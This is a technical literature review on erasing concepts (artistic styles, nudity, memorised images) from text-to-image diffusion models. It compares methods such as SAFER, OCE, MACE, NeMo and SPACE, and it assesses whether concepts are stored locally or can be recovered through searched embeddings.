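SAFER, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, proposed in March 2025, removes directions from the text embedding and puts nothing in their place:

1. Learn an embedding for the concept from one reference image.
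2. Insert it into many different prompts and collect their text embeddings.
3. Find the direction $u$ that accounts for most of these embeddings, by singular value decomposition.
4. Replace the cross-attention matrix $W$ with $W(I-uu^T)$, where $u$ has length 1.
5. Repeat with further reference images, multiplying by another projection for each.

Each image adds at most one to the rank of the change, so this edit is low-rank. In sample images, removing the first direction for Van Gogh eliminated his style, but removing the second did not.

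The first direction may contain more than the concept. Chen and colleagues assume that everything else in the prompts averages to zero, but the prompts also share wording and whatever features the encoder gives to all text. The decomposition can't separate these from the concept.

Multiplying the projections can also leave part of the target behind, because the directions from different images may not be perpendicular. In the three-number example, removing the direction of $u_2$ from $(1,2,2)$ and then the direction of $u_1$ gives $(0,\,0.5,\,2)$. Projecting out the span of both directions at once gives $(0,0,2)$.

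Chen and colleagues use Monet to illustrate the value of a larger subspace. A direction derived from his name failed on prompts that mentioned water lilies. One learned from *Water Lilies* worked on those prompts but left traces of his style when the prompt referred to *Impression, Sunrise*. Adding more of his paintings removed those traces. The only evidence for this step is sample images.

Chen and colleagues measured how well the method erased the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A classifier recognised the erased class in 8.2% of images and synonyms of it in 8.0%, whereas UCE left 13.5% and 23.2%. But accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 98.6% to 91.1%, a larger drop than with UCE (98.5%) or MACE (97.4%). When they erased "cat", it fell to 86.4%. They describe the other classes as unaffected, which these figures contradict.

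### Orthogonal Concept Erasure: rotating the keys

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that adding a correction to a matrix, as UCE does, disturbs too much at once. Their method, OCE, multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects the original matrix's columns together, preserving their lengths and the angles between them.

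The idea came from a small experiment with the prompt "cat". Halving every key and value weight had almost no effect on the image. Applying the same rotation to every column changed what the image showed, and rotating each column separately ruined its quality. The first result suggests that a model can tolerate a good deal of uniform shrinkage, which is relevant to SPACE. But SPACE subtracts the same amount from every weight instead of scaling them all, so it also changes the columns' directions. A clearly named object like a cat may also be easier to keep than a style.

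OCE finds the subspace spanned by the targets' keys and the subspace spanned by the anchors' keys. Let $R$ and $R_*$ be the projections onto them, and let $C_0$ contain the preserved embeddings. Apart from constants and weighting factors, the objective is

$$\min_{Q^TQ=I}\ 2\,\text{tr}\big((I-R_*)\,QR\big)+\|QWC_0-WC_0\|_F^2$$

The first term penalises target directions that lie outside the anchor subspace. The second keeps each preserved concept's key unchanged. A singular value decomposition gives the best $Q$ directly.

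The first term doesn't specifically move the target onto the anchor. If the anchor's key is $(0,1)$ and the target's is $(0.8,\,0.6)$, the part of the target's key outside the anchor subspace is $(0.8,0)$. The trace starts at 0.64 and falls to zero when the target's key reaches $(0,1)$, but it falls further, to −0.8, if the key turns all the way to $(-1,0)$. Only the preservation term limits the rotation. This fits Sun and colleagues' acknowledgement that images may show something between concepts instead of the chosen anchor. The choice of anchor still affects the result. Across five CIFAR-10 classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 4.6% of images with related anchors, 6.2% with random anchors and 7.4% with an empty one. But an unrelated anchor can also work fairly well. After they erased 100 celebrities using "car" as the anchor, a classifier recognised 4.5% of the erased faces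 and 94.7% of the preserved ones, compared with 3.4% and 94.4% using "celebrity".

The edit changes only the key matrices. The target word's value vector therefore stays the same, and erasure depends on changing how strongly image positions attend to that word.

The 100-celebrity test also gives a direct comparison between erasing a subspace and erasing individual vectors:

| Edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Erased faces recognised | Preserved faces recognised | FID on COCO |
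|---|---|---|---|
| OCE, separate vectors | 7.6% | 91.4% | 20.8 |
| OCE, target subspace | 3.4% | 94.4% | 18.3 |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% | 18.4 |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% | 20.9 |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% | 28.1 |

Treating the targets as a subspace improved both erasure and preservation, presumably because 100 separate mappings conflict with one another. The gain is modest, and the lead over SPEED is even smaller. In the SPEED paper, the method's preservation rate was seven points lower than in this comparison, and UCE left no erased face recognisable. Differences in set-up between papers can evidently affect the results more than the choice among the best methods does.

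OCE removes nudity more robustly than UCE. NudeNet flagged 5% of OCE's images from Ring-A-Bell prompts and 12% from MMA prompts, compared with 39% and 38% for UCE. Adding RECE's search for embeddings that still evoke the concept lowered OCE's rates to 0% and 1%. But these attacks work through prompts, so the rates can't be compared with SuMa's results against learned embeddings.

### Earlier low-rank edits: SPM and MACE

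Several earlier methods limited the rank of the change without trying to identify a concept's subspace. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) introduced SPM, which attaches a rank-one adapter to each U-Net layer. Its training also keeps the noise estimates for nearby concepts the same. In Chen and colleagues' tests on I2P prompts, SPM reduced NudeNet's detections only from 376 to 221, while MACE reduced them to 29 and SAFER to 22. The three methods differ in much more than rank, so these results don't isolate its effect.

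*MACE*, published in 2024, first uses a closed-form edit to remove the traces that a target leaves in the embeddings of the words around it. It then trains a separate low-rank adapter for each concept on the key and value matrices, so that image positions attend less to the target's name. Finally, another least-squares formula merges the adapters into one matrix.

Low-rank edits can evidently still interfere with one another, so the merging step matters when there are many targets. When a simple weighted sum of the adapters was used to erase 100 celebrities, a classifier recognised only 32.2% of the preserved ones. The least-squares merger raised this to 61.8%, though it left 18.7% of the erased celebrities recognisable. Concentrating the training on later denoising steps, when individual faces take shape, raised recognition of the preserved celebrities to 84.6% and reduced recognition of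 the erased ones to 4.3%.

### How many dimensions are enough?

An edit with too few dimensions misses variants of the concept, while one with too many may remove directions that neighbouring concepts also use. The experiments on SuMa and STEREO show the first risk, as recovery fell from 85% to 3% with a third embedding. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show that a projection can damage other classes, but not how the damage grows with each added direction. Sun and colleagues instead varied the strength of the edit. Raising the weight on erasure from 900 to 1,200 reduced recognition of erased celebrities from 3.4% to 2.0%, but also reduced recognition of preserved ones from 94.4% to 89.7%.

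*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of preservation at different ranks, and it found that more dimensions helped. The method groups the targets under a broader parent concept and confines each adapter to directions that should leave the parent alone. A rank of one captured 89.79% of the information about those directions, and the parent's CLIP score was 25.43, compared with 25.19 for an ordinary adapter. The captured share and the CLIP score rose to 98.01% and 26.10 at rank three, and to 98.53% and 26.21 at rank five. Ranks of seven and nine added little. Extra dimensions harm preservation only if the preserved concepts use them, so the choice of directions matters as much as their number.

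None of these experiments varies the number of dimensions while measuring both recovery of the removed concept under attack and damage to closely related concepts. Other papers justify their choice by argument. *TRACE* (2025) recommends adapters of rank four or even one per concept, to limit their capacity and interference. *DyME* (2025) uses rank eight and relies on constraints that keep the adapters for different concepts orthogonal. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) proposes letting the subspace grow as learned embeddings reveal missed variants, while protecting a bank of concepts to keep.

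*CleanVideo* (2026) argues mathematically for low dimension in video models by deriving an upper limit on the rank of the changes that a text condition can cause through cross-attention. For one layer with 16 attention heads of 64 dimensions each, the limit is 2,048, compared with more than 10,000 hidden dimensions. That is still hundreds of times more than the three embeddings in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The limit follows from the size of the layer, so it is the same for every concept and doesn't show how many directions must be edited to remove "Van Gogh" or "nudity".

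## Are concepts stored in a small set of weights?

Experiments provide good evidence that changing a few weights can stop a model from drawing a concept in response to ordinary prompts. P-ESD did this for nudity by pruning 0.0012% of the weights. There is little experimental support for the much stronger claim that the concept is stored only in those weights, so that removing them removes the concept. However, most of the detailed evidence comes from single memorised images, not from styles or objects.

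### A circuit with two paths

Suppose one unit in a network computes $h=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with both weights equal to 1, and the later layers draw a certain picture whenever $h$ reaches 1. The usual prompt produces the inputs $(1,0)$, so $h=1$ and the picture appears. Setting $w_1$ to zero makes $h$ zero for that prompt, and the picture disappears. But a different text embedding that produces the inputs $(0,1)$ still gives $h=1$ through $w_2$, so the picture appears.

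The later layers generate the picture, and the edit leaves them unchanged. Even if $w_1$ and $w_2$ were both zero, retraining one of them would bring the picture back. An editor who tries only the usual prompt will wrongly conclude that $w_1$ stores the picture. The Wanda score, which multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input, supports the same mistake, because for that prompt it is 1 for $w_1$ and 0 for $w_2$. With the other embedding, the scores are reversed.

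We can test whether an edit has removed a concept or only blocked some inputs from producing it by searching for other inputs that still produce the concept. We can also check whether a selection method picks the same weights for those inputs.

### Memorised images and the case for locality

Stable Diffusion reproduces some training images almost exactly when given their captions, whatever the starting noise. This is called verbatim memorisation. In template memorisation, only part of the image recurs, such as the background or the layout. Memorised images are useful for testing locality because each has a single original, unlike a concept such as "Van Gogh", so a copy-detection network can check whether the model has reproduced it.

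Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the neurons behind 500 memorised prompts. A neuron here is one output of a value matrix, so switching it off amounts to setting a row of 768 weights to zero. They searched the cross-attention layers in the first half and the middle of the U-Net, where blocking the values reduced copying most. For each prompt, their method, NeMo, works as follows:

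1. Measure how similar the first denoising step is across different starting noises. It is unusually similar for memorised prompts.
2. Switch off the neurons whose activity is furthest from normal, and keep adding more until the similarity falls to an ordinary level.
3. Switch them back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and leave off only those whose return revives the copying.

The median set contained four neurons for a verbatim prompt and 21 for a template prompt, and a single neuron was enough for 28 verbatim prompts. Switching off the selected neurons reduced the median similarity between verbatim images and their originals from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. Two neurons in the first layer, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Image quality on COCO captions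 hardly changed even with 750 neurons switched off.

The third step partly explains why the sets are so small. Without it, the medians were 26.5 neurons for verbatim prompts and 674.5 for template prompts. The step searches for a small set that is enough to stop the copying, so it discards neurons that may also contribute to it. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the selected neurons trigger the copying, which other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional and fully connected layers, then carry out. The selected neurons would correspond to $w_1$ in the circuit above.

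In a second study, *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024), Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues found that different memorised images depend on much the same weights. They applied the score later used in ConceptPrune to the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using ten sets of ten memorised prompts. For each set, they used the score to select less than 1% of the weights considered. The selections overlapped heavily, especially in the early down-sampling blocks and the up-sampling blocks. Pruning the weights selected with any one set also reduced copying on the other 490 prompts. The pattern was similar in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

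Chavhan and colleagues conclude that memorisation occupies a compact and possibly unique region of the model. But some overlap between the weights selected for different sets of prompts was likely anyway, because the score includes the size of each weight, which is the same for every set. They also used the empty prompt as the reference, so weights that respond to any text could be selected. They don't report the overlap for sets of ordinary captions, which would show how much of the overlap is specific to memorisation.

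The success on the other 490 prompts also counts against the idea that the pruned weights store the images. Weights found using ten images can hardly contain the details of hundreds of others. They are more likely part of a mechanism that many memorised images share, such as a strong response to particular captions.

### Other embeddings bring the images back

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) rejects the main assumption of *Finding NeMo*, and all five researchers who wrote the earlier paper also worked on this one. They pruned a model, froze its weights and searched for a text embedding that would still produce the memorised image. The search, called DoRI, starts from the embedding of the original caption and adjusts it by gradient descent for 50 steps, using the model's ordinary training loss on that one image. An image counts as recovered if at least one of ten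 generated images scores above 0.7 for similarity to the original.

The table shows the share of verbatim images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced. "Wanda" is the pruning method of Chavhan and colleagues.

| Edit | Original caption | Embedding found by DoRI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | Not applicable |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| ESD | 11% | 98% |
| Concept Ablation | 29% | 97% |
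| None, images not memorised | 0% | 0–2% |

The last row is essential because a long enough search can make the model produce almost any image. An embedding has 59,136 numbers and the latent image only 16,384, so an embedding can hold more than enough information to specify an image. When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 steps on 100 ordinary photographs, it reproduced all of them. Photographs that the model had not memorised took about 500 steps, and images that it had generated from ordinary captions took up to 200. After pruning with NeMo, one step recovered 73% of the memorised images. The limit of 50 steps therefore separates memorised images from others fairly well, though the difference is one of degree.

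Pruning still offers some protection against people who can only type prompts. UnlearnDiff, which Kowalczuk and colleagues adapted to search for prompts made of real tokens, recovered none of the images after either kind of pruning. Heavier pruning with Wanda, which removed 10% of the weights instead of 1%, eliminated the memorised images but severely damaged the model's other output.

### Does one image lead to one set of weights?

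The recovered images show that the model could still produce them by another path after pruning. Kowalczuk and colleagues then ran three tests to see whether the paths to one image have anything in common.

They first searched for a single image starting from 100 random embeddings. All 100 attempts succeeded, and the resulting embeddings were further apart than their starting points. This alone is weak evidence about the weights, since two embeddings can be far apart in directions that barely affect the model.

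The second test therefore measured how much the model's activations differed between the 100 embeddings in the first denoising step, with the starting noise held fixed. The differences were about as large as those between captions of 100 different memorised images, though slightly smaller in the layers that Wanda prunes. Embeddings that produce the same image can evidently activate the model in quite different ways at the first step.

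Finally, they ran the pruning methods separately on each embedding and compared the selected weights. They measured agreement by dividing the number of weights in both selections by the number in at least one. Agreement was below 0.6 in most layers for Wanda. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but three of the seven layers counted as perfect agreement only because NeMo selected no weights in them.

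An agreement score of 0.6 is not especially low, since two selections of equal size with that score share 75% of their weights. It matters more that selections for the same image agreed no better than selections for different images. This fits the overlap that Chavhan and colleagues found. They took that overlap as evidence of a region devoted to memorisation, but it also means that the score is weak evidence of where any particular image is stored.

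Kowalczuk and colleagues also point out that NeMo and Wanda identify different layers as important. That is weaker evidence, because NeMo can select only value neurons and Wanda only feed-forward weights, so they cannot choose the same weights. None of these tests rules out a small set of essential weights somewhere else. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that self-attention or convolutional layers might show signs of locality, though the NeMo paper had found that switching off convolutional neurons didn't reduce copying.

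### Removing images without choosing weights first

As an alternative to pruning, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model. They first ran the captions of memorised images through a pruned model to make substitutes with similar content that weren't copies. During training, they repeatedly searched for embeddings that still made the model reproduce the original images, and trained it to produce the substitutes instead. They also mixed in ordinary captioned images to protect the model's other abilities.

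After five passes through the data, DoRI recovered only about 2% of the images. FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the same procedure left 6% recoverable, compared with 53% after Wanda and 100% after NeMo. The removal also persisted after further fine-tuning on other images.

They conclude that reliable removal requires changes throughout the model. The experiment shows that such changes can work, but not that they are necessary. SISS, an earlier method for removing single images, also fine-tunes the whole U-Net, and DoRI still recovered 39% of the images afterwards. Training against many different triggers may therefore matter more than how many weights change. The same training failed with low-rank adapters, but those can alter every entry of a matrix, so their failure doesn't show whether a sparse change would work. A better test would run the adversarial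 training with a mask that lets only a small share of the weights change.

### From single images to styles and objects

Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguish a memorised image from a concept. A model should still be able to draw cars after one photograph of a car is removed, but not after the concept "car" is erased. ESD and Concept Ablation did badly in their test partly because neither was designed to remove individual images. The 97% and 98% recovery rates therefore do not estimate how often an erased style would return.

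Concepts may be more spread out than single images, because a style appears in many compositions and in response to many prompts, which gives the model more ways to produce it. NeMo's results also suggest this. Template images vary more than verbatim ones, and about a third of the template prompts involved 50 or more neurons. Nguyen and colleagues found embeddings that revived erased concepts despite differing considerably from the erased embeddings, which also suggests that the model can produce a concept in several ways.

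But the corresponding test is harder for a style, because a style has no single original to recover. If a long search finds an embedding that yields a Van Gogh painting, the model may have retained his style, or the embedding may just specify the picture in detail. An experiment on concepts would need a control like the one for unmemorised photographs, perhaps a style the model never learned. It could also use ConceptPrune's score to select weights from many different triggers for the same style, then compare the selections with those for other styles. Kowalczuk and colleagues did neither for styles or objects.

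### What causal tracing finds

Causal tracing examines styles and objects directly, but it tests whole layers. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran Stable Diffusion once with a normal prompt and once with noise added to the embedding of the key word, such as "Van Gogh". They then repeated the noisy run, each time copying in one layer's activations from the normal run. If the image matched the prompt again, they classed that layer as causal.

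The causal layers in the U-Net were scattered, and they differed by the kind of content. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colour or action. Most cross-attention layers were not causal, and the one in the middle block was causal only for action.

This result may not contradict the success of edits to cross-attention, because the test restores only one layer at a time. The prompt enters the U-Net through many cross-attention layers, so restoring one may have little effect while the rest still receive a corrupted name. Similarly, if the picture in the two-path circuit required both inputs, restoring either alone would do nothing.

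Conversely, a layer can be causal without storing the concept in its weights. Basu and colleagues copied activations from the normal run at every denoising step, and after the first few steps those activations presumably carry much of the image already forming. In another experiment, restoring certain layers brought back something close to the original image even when the whole text embedding was corrupted.

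In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer was causal, at the last token of the key phrase. Basu and colleagues used this to build DIFF-QUICKFIX, which edits one matrix in that layer with a least-squares formula similar to UCE's. The edit took under a second and lowered the CLIP score for erased styles and objects about as much as ESD and Concept Ablation did. The same edit had no such effect in any of the other 11 self-attention layers.

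DIFF-QUICKFIX is perhaps the clearest example of suppressing a concept without removing it. It edits the text encoder so that the U-Net receives a different embedding for "Van Gogh", but it leaves the U-Net's own weights unchanged. Anyone who supplies the original embedding or swaps in the original text encoder will therefore get the style back.

These findings don't fully extend to larger models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that only about 5% of SDXL's U-Net layers were causal, far fewer than in the earlier Stable Diffusion models. SDXL's text encoders had no single causal layer. The paper suggests that such a layer appears only when a model's sole text encoder is CLIP.

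### Diffusion transformers

Many newer image models replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar attention blocks. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) searched three of these models, PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, for the blocks that matter most to a concept. For each block, they measured how much the concept's tokens contributed to the image, combining the attention those tokens received with the size of their value vectors. They then gave the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as one with "a character" in place of "the Batman", and gave the other blocks the original prompt.

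In PixArt-α, withholding an artist's name from four blocks was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested. Removing Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, celebrities and landmarks depended on fewer blocks than animals did. The important blocks formed a narrow group in SANA but were more spread out in PixArt-α.

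Van Gogh's style is the standard target in erasure research, but by this measure it is one of the more widely distributed styles. A method that removes it may therefore also work on more localised styles, but a set of weights that is large enough for another artist's style may be too small for Van Gogh's.

Zarei and colleagues also found that fine-tuning only the selected blocks preserved other content better than fine-tuning all of them, so localisation can help an editor limit the damage. But a block contains many weights, and withholding a name shows where the model reads it, which may not be where the model stores the ability to draw what the name refers to.

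### Why SPACE's zeros don't locate a concept

Novello and Tonello found extra zeros in SDXL's middle block after erasing Van Gogh's style. This might mean that the model stored the style there, but the block may have had smaller weights to begin with. With the penalty switched off, there were almost no zeros in any block, so the pattern comes from the penalty.

Zeros produced in this way mark the weights whose removal raises the loss least, whether or not those weights are related to Van Gogh. In the earlier two-weight example, SPACE shrank the weight that carried the target and set the anchor's weight to zero, so anyone using the zeros to locate the target would have found the anchor instead.

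Causal tracing does not independently support the idea that the middle block stores style. Basu and colleagues found that the block's cross-attention was causal for action but not for style, although they studied a smaller model. Even if an edit zeroed certain weights only when Van Gogh was the target, those weights would need to pass a test like DoRI's before anyone could say that the model stored his style in them.

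## What happens to erasure and to other concepts as sparsity rises?

The effect of sparsity depends on what is sparse. A sparser weight change usually weakens erasure. When a mask limits which weights an edit may change, a smaller mask keeps the model closer to the original, and an empty mask leaves the target concept intact. Lowering the rank of the change has a similar effect.

SPACE, by contrast, penalizes the weights themselves, so raising the penalty moves the model further from the original. At the limit, every key and value is zero, so the prompt no longer affects the image and the model loses the target along with everything else a user might ask for. The word "sparse" can be confusing for ConceptPrune, because enlarging its mask makes the weights sparser but changes more of them. In all these methods, moving the weights further from their original values tends to remove more of the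 target, and usually more of other concepts too.

### Five penalty strengths on Juggernaut-XL

Novello and Tonello erased nudity from Juggernaut-XL at five values of the penalty strength $\lambda$. The table gives the number of images that NudeNet flagged and the body parts it detected in them. The KID is for prompts that don't involve nudity.

| Edit | Images flagged | Breasts, genitals or buttocks | Bellies, armpits or feet | KID, other prompts |
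|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 58 | 101 | Not applicable |
| UCE | 55 | 37 | 45 | 0.004 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.025$ | 48 | 22 | 53 | 0.004 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.028$ | 51 | 17 | 46 | 0.004 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.03$ | 30 | 6 | 30 | 0.006 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.032$ | 29 | 8 | 27 | 0.007 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.04$ | 19 | 0 | 14 | 0.011 |

A stronger penalty clearly removes more nudity overall, but not at every step. Between the first two settings, the number of flagged images rises from 48 to 51, even though the detector found fewer body parts of both kinds. This rise is probably noise, since a count of 50 has a standard error of nearly six images if each of the 142 prompts is an independent trial. The drop from 51 to 30 is less likely to be noise, and $\lambda$ increased by only 7% between those settings, so the result may be quite sensitive to tuning.

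Because UCE had different target wording, only the five SPACE rows are directly comparable.

Damage to images from other prompts also increases. At the two weakest settings, KID is no higher than UCE's, but at the strongest it is nearly three times as high. A KID of 0.011 is hard to translate into visible damage. As a rough comparison, SPACE's Van Gogh edit on SDXL gave Warhol images a KID of 0.014 and lowered their CLIP accuracy from 98% to 74%.

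Novello and Tonello illustrate preservation on Juggernaut-XL with sample images of animals, landscapes, professions, celebrities and other subjects. They generated these samples at $\lambda=0.028$, where the detector still flagged 51 images, only four fewer than with UCE. The samples therefore provide little evidence about preservation at the settings that removed most of the nudity.

The best $\lambda$ is reported to transfer well across similar tasks and architectures. The same value did work for all the main artist tests on SDXL. For nudity, though, $\lambda=0.021$ cut the number of flagged images on SDXL by 74%, while Juggernaut-XL needed almost twice that $\lambda$ for a similar reduction. The two edits used slightly different target prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

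### What erasing Van Gogh does to other styles

Novello and Tonello also varied $\lambda$ while erasing Van Gogh's style from SDXL. His style remained under a weak penalty, while a very strong one also erased the styles they wanted to keep. They chose an intermediate value, 0.0225, which still damaged other styles considerably. The table gives CLIP accuracy when Van Gogh was the only target.

| Method | Van Gogh (target) | Monet | Picasso | Watercolour | Hokusai | Warhol |
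|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SDXL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| UCE | 86% | 94% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| SPEED | 92% | 94% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| SAFREE | 78% | 86% | 98% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Concept Ablation | 76% | 88% | 82% | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| SPACE | 72% | 88% | 58% | 92% | 100% | 74% |

After the SPACE edit, Picasso's accuracy was lower than Van Gogh's, and Warhol's was only two points higher. CLIP scores show the same problem, falling by 3.8 points for Van Gogh, 4.5 for Warhol and 6.2 for Picasso. Picasso's images also changed almost as much as Van Gogh's, with a KID of 0.050 against 0.057.

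In this test, SPACE erased other styles as well as Van Gogh's. It lowered accuracy on Van Gogh by four points more than Concept Ablation did, but average accuracy on the five other styles was 82.4%, against 91.6% for Concept Ablation. The four-point difference would be two images if each style was tested on 50, which would explain why every accuracy in the table is an even number. Novello and Tonello nevertheless claim that SPACE has the best trade-off between erasure and preservation, and say that other closed-form methods either fail to erase the target or erase other styles too.

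The evidence supports the claim better when the edit has two targets. After Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh and Monet together, SPACE had an average accuracy of 71% on the targets and 92% on the four remaining styles. RECE had 78% and 84%, so SPACE erased more of the targets and preserved more of the other styles. Concept Ablation preserved slightly more than SPACE, at 95%, but its accuracy on the targets was still 80%.

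Accuracy for Picasso was 92% in the two-target edit, compared with 58% in the single-target edit, although $\lambda$ was the same. Erasing an extra artist should, if anything, have made his style harder to preserve. Collateral loss evidently depends on more than the strength of the penalty.

In another test, UCE damaged both target and preserved styles as the list of artists grew, while SPACE did better. But Novello and Tonello raised $\lambda$ from 0.015 to 0.025 during the test, so it doesn't show how a fixed penalty would perform with more targets.

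Upman and colleagues offer an explanation of collateral loss that has nothing to do with sparsity: the direction that represents a target also contains features that other concepts use, such as colour and brushwork. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes that whole direction from the value vectors during generation. Their own method, CARE, first adjusts it:

$$d=\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^TB+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

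Here $t$ is the target's value vector, and the $M$ rows of $B$ are the value vectors of concepts to keep. The inverse shrinks the components of $t$ along directions where those vectors are large. A large $\gamma$ gives AdaVD's direction, while a small $\gamma$ protects the kept concepts more.

Suppose the target's value vector is $(1,1)$ and one kept concept's is $(1,0)$. Removing the target's direction reduces the target to zero but turns the kept vector into $(0.5,\,-0.5)$. With $\gamma=0.5$, CARE removes the direction $(1,3)$ instead. The kept vector becomes $(0.9,\,-0.3)$, which is much closer to the original. The target becomes $(0.6,\,-0.2)$, so it retains some of what the two concepts share.

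When Upman and colleagues erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE erased his style more strongly than AdaVD, with a CLIP score of 23.63 against 24.87. CARE also preserved the styles of Picasso (FID 5.86 against 6.82) and Caravaggio (4.80 against 6.84) better, though Warhol's slightly worse (8.59 against 8.36). Choosing a better direction can therefore improve erasure and preservation together, but not always. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse jointly, CARE protected other concepts better but erased Mickey less, with a CLIP score of 22.55 against AdaVD's 19.93.

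### Do the zeros erase the style?

In the sweep on Juggernaut-XL, $\lambda$ affects erasure, but the zeros may not be the cause, because a larger $\lambda$ also shrinks the weights that remain nonzero. The two-weight example separates these effects. At $\lambda=0.5$, SPACE sets the second weight to zero and lowers the target's output to 0.475. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 adds no zeros but lowers the output further, to 0.35. Both weights reach zero at $\lambda=2.4$.

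In this example, the zero in the second weight doesn't affect erasure, because the target's embedding, $(1,0)$, doesn't use that weight. If we keep the zero but refit the first weight without the penalty, the target's output returns to 0.6, which is UCE's result. Real embeddings use nearly every weight, so zeros in SDXL do affect the target. But the example shows that sparsity and erasure can rise together without one causing the other.

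Novello and Tonello's two tests of sparsity don't establish whether it explains SPACE's better erasure. The run with $\lambda=0$ only reproduced UCE's solution. Raising UCE's erasure weight didn't remove the style cleanly either, but that term and the sparsity penalty do different things. In the two-weight example, multiplying UCE's erasure term by ten lowers the target's output to 0.27, and no multiple can lower it below the anchor's 0.2, whereas the penalty can lower it to zero. SPACE may succeed where UCE fails because it lowers the target's output below the anchor's, whether or not the resulting matrix is sparse.

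The experiments lack a control run with the penalty on and no target. This run would take almost no compute, because uniform shrinkage needs no loop or text embeddings. If Van Gogh's style mostly survived this shrinkage but disappeared in the full SPACE edit, the concept terms would be causing most of the erasure. If it disappeared in both, SPACE would largely be weakening the prompt. In the two-weight example, shrinkage alone accounts for nearly half of the fall in the target's output.

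Two further runs would help to interpret the result:

- **An unrelated target.** Erasing "parachute" with the same $\lambda$ would show whether Van Gogh's style survives an edit that has concept terms but isn't aimed at him.
- **The same zeros without the shrinkage.** Refitting the nonzero weights with the penalty off would show whether the pattern of zeros is enough to erase the style.

The preprint doesn't describe any of these runs. The damage to other styles provides some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. Picasso's losses suggest an effect well beyond the target, while Hokusai's CLIP score fell by only 0.8, which suggests that the prompt has not lost its influence for every style. Styles may differ in how much weakening of the prompt they tolerate.

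### Why the loop continues after the zeros settle

The number of zeros also does not determine how well an edit preserves other concepts, since the concepts Monet and Dalí recovered only after sparsity had levelled off. Novello and Tonello compare this late recovery with other sparsity-based unlearning methods, which often need a final round of fine-tuning on the concepts to be kept.

Recovery may be slow because artists' names probably have similar embeddings, so a step that changes the output for one also changes the output for the other. Suppose a target and a preserved concept have embeddings of length one and a cosine similarity of 0.9. Without the penalty, the momentum and the closeness term, the loss curves in proportion to $1+0.9$ along the part of the error that the two concepts share and $1-0.9$ along the part on which they differ. The optimizer therefore corrects the shared part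 19 times as fast.

If the target concept's output has to move a distance of 1, the first step moves it by 0.5 but also moves the preserved concept's output by 0.45. The algorithm corrects this error slowly, and the preserved output is still off by 0.22 after 16 steps.

In a full matrix, small weights can reach zero before this separation is complete. An editor who stops when sparsity levels off will therefore have about the right number of zeros but poorly fitted values in the remaining entries. Momentum speeds up the process but doesn't change which part is hardest.

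### Faces and objects

Novello and Tonello find that celebrities and objects often don't need the penalty, and illustrate this with six celebrities on Juggernaut-XL. This fits poorly with their explanation of why dense edits fail on SDXL. If size alone made dense edits ineffective, they should fail on both "Keanu Reeves" and "Van Gogh", which pass through the same key and value matrices. Something else must matter too, either the type of concept, as their hypothesis about localised and diffuse features suggests, or the way prompts refer to it. A celebrity's name usually appears in the prompt, but a prompt can evoke a style or nudity indirectly.

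Celebrities aren't simple by every test, however. When Nguyen and colleagues used SuMa's mapping loss alone, the CCE attack recovered three celebrities 57% to 73% of the time, compared with 29% to 37% for three object classes and 76% for Van Gogh. By this measure, celebrities resemble styles more than objects. It may be easy to stop ordinary prompts from producing a face even when it is hard to block every other way of generating it.

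### Larger masks and more directions

Few studies compare results across mask sizes. Chavhan and colleagues set ConceptPrune's selection rate $k$ at 2% for artists and objects, 1% for nudity and 5% for changing the gender of people in images, but don't publish results at several values for the same concept. The gender edit also combined the masks from 20 denoising steps instead of about ten. It changed the apparent gender in 87% of cases but sometimes removed the person. The larger mask might explain the removals, or features associated with men and women might overlap with those for people in general.

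When masks for several objects were combined, a classifier still recognised the erased objects in 7% of images, compared with an average of 1.8% for single-object edits. The combined mask removes every weight that the separate masks do, so this suggests that removing more weights doesn't always remove more of the concept, though the difference could come from the choice of objects. On memorised images, by contrast, Kowalczuk and colleagues found that a larger mask removed more but severely damaged other output.

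In the most direct comparison of masks, Mola and colleagues tested SPARE with half the entries masked. The mask had almost no effect on average, but it made a large difference in some cases. When photographs of objects were the only preserved examples, it raised recognition of other styles from 76% to 86% after "crayon" was removed, but lowered it from 98% to 93% after "cubism" was removed. The mask still let half the entries change, far more than the masks in pruning methods do, so a much more restrictive mask might have different effects.

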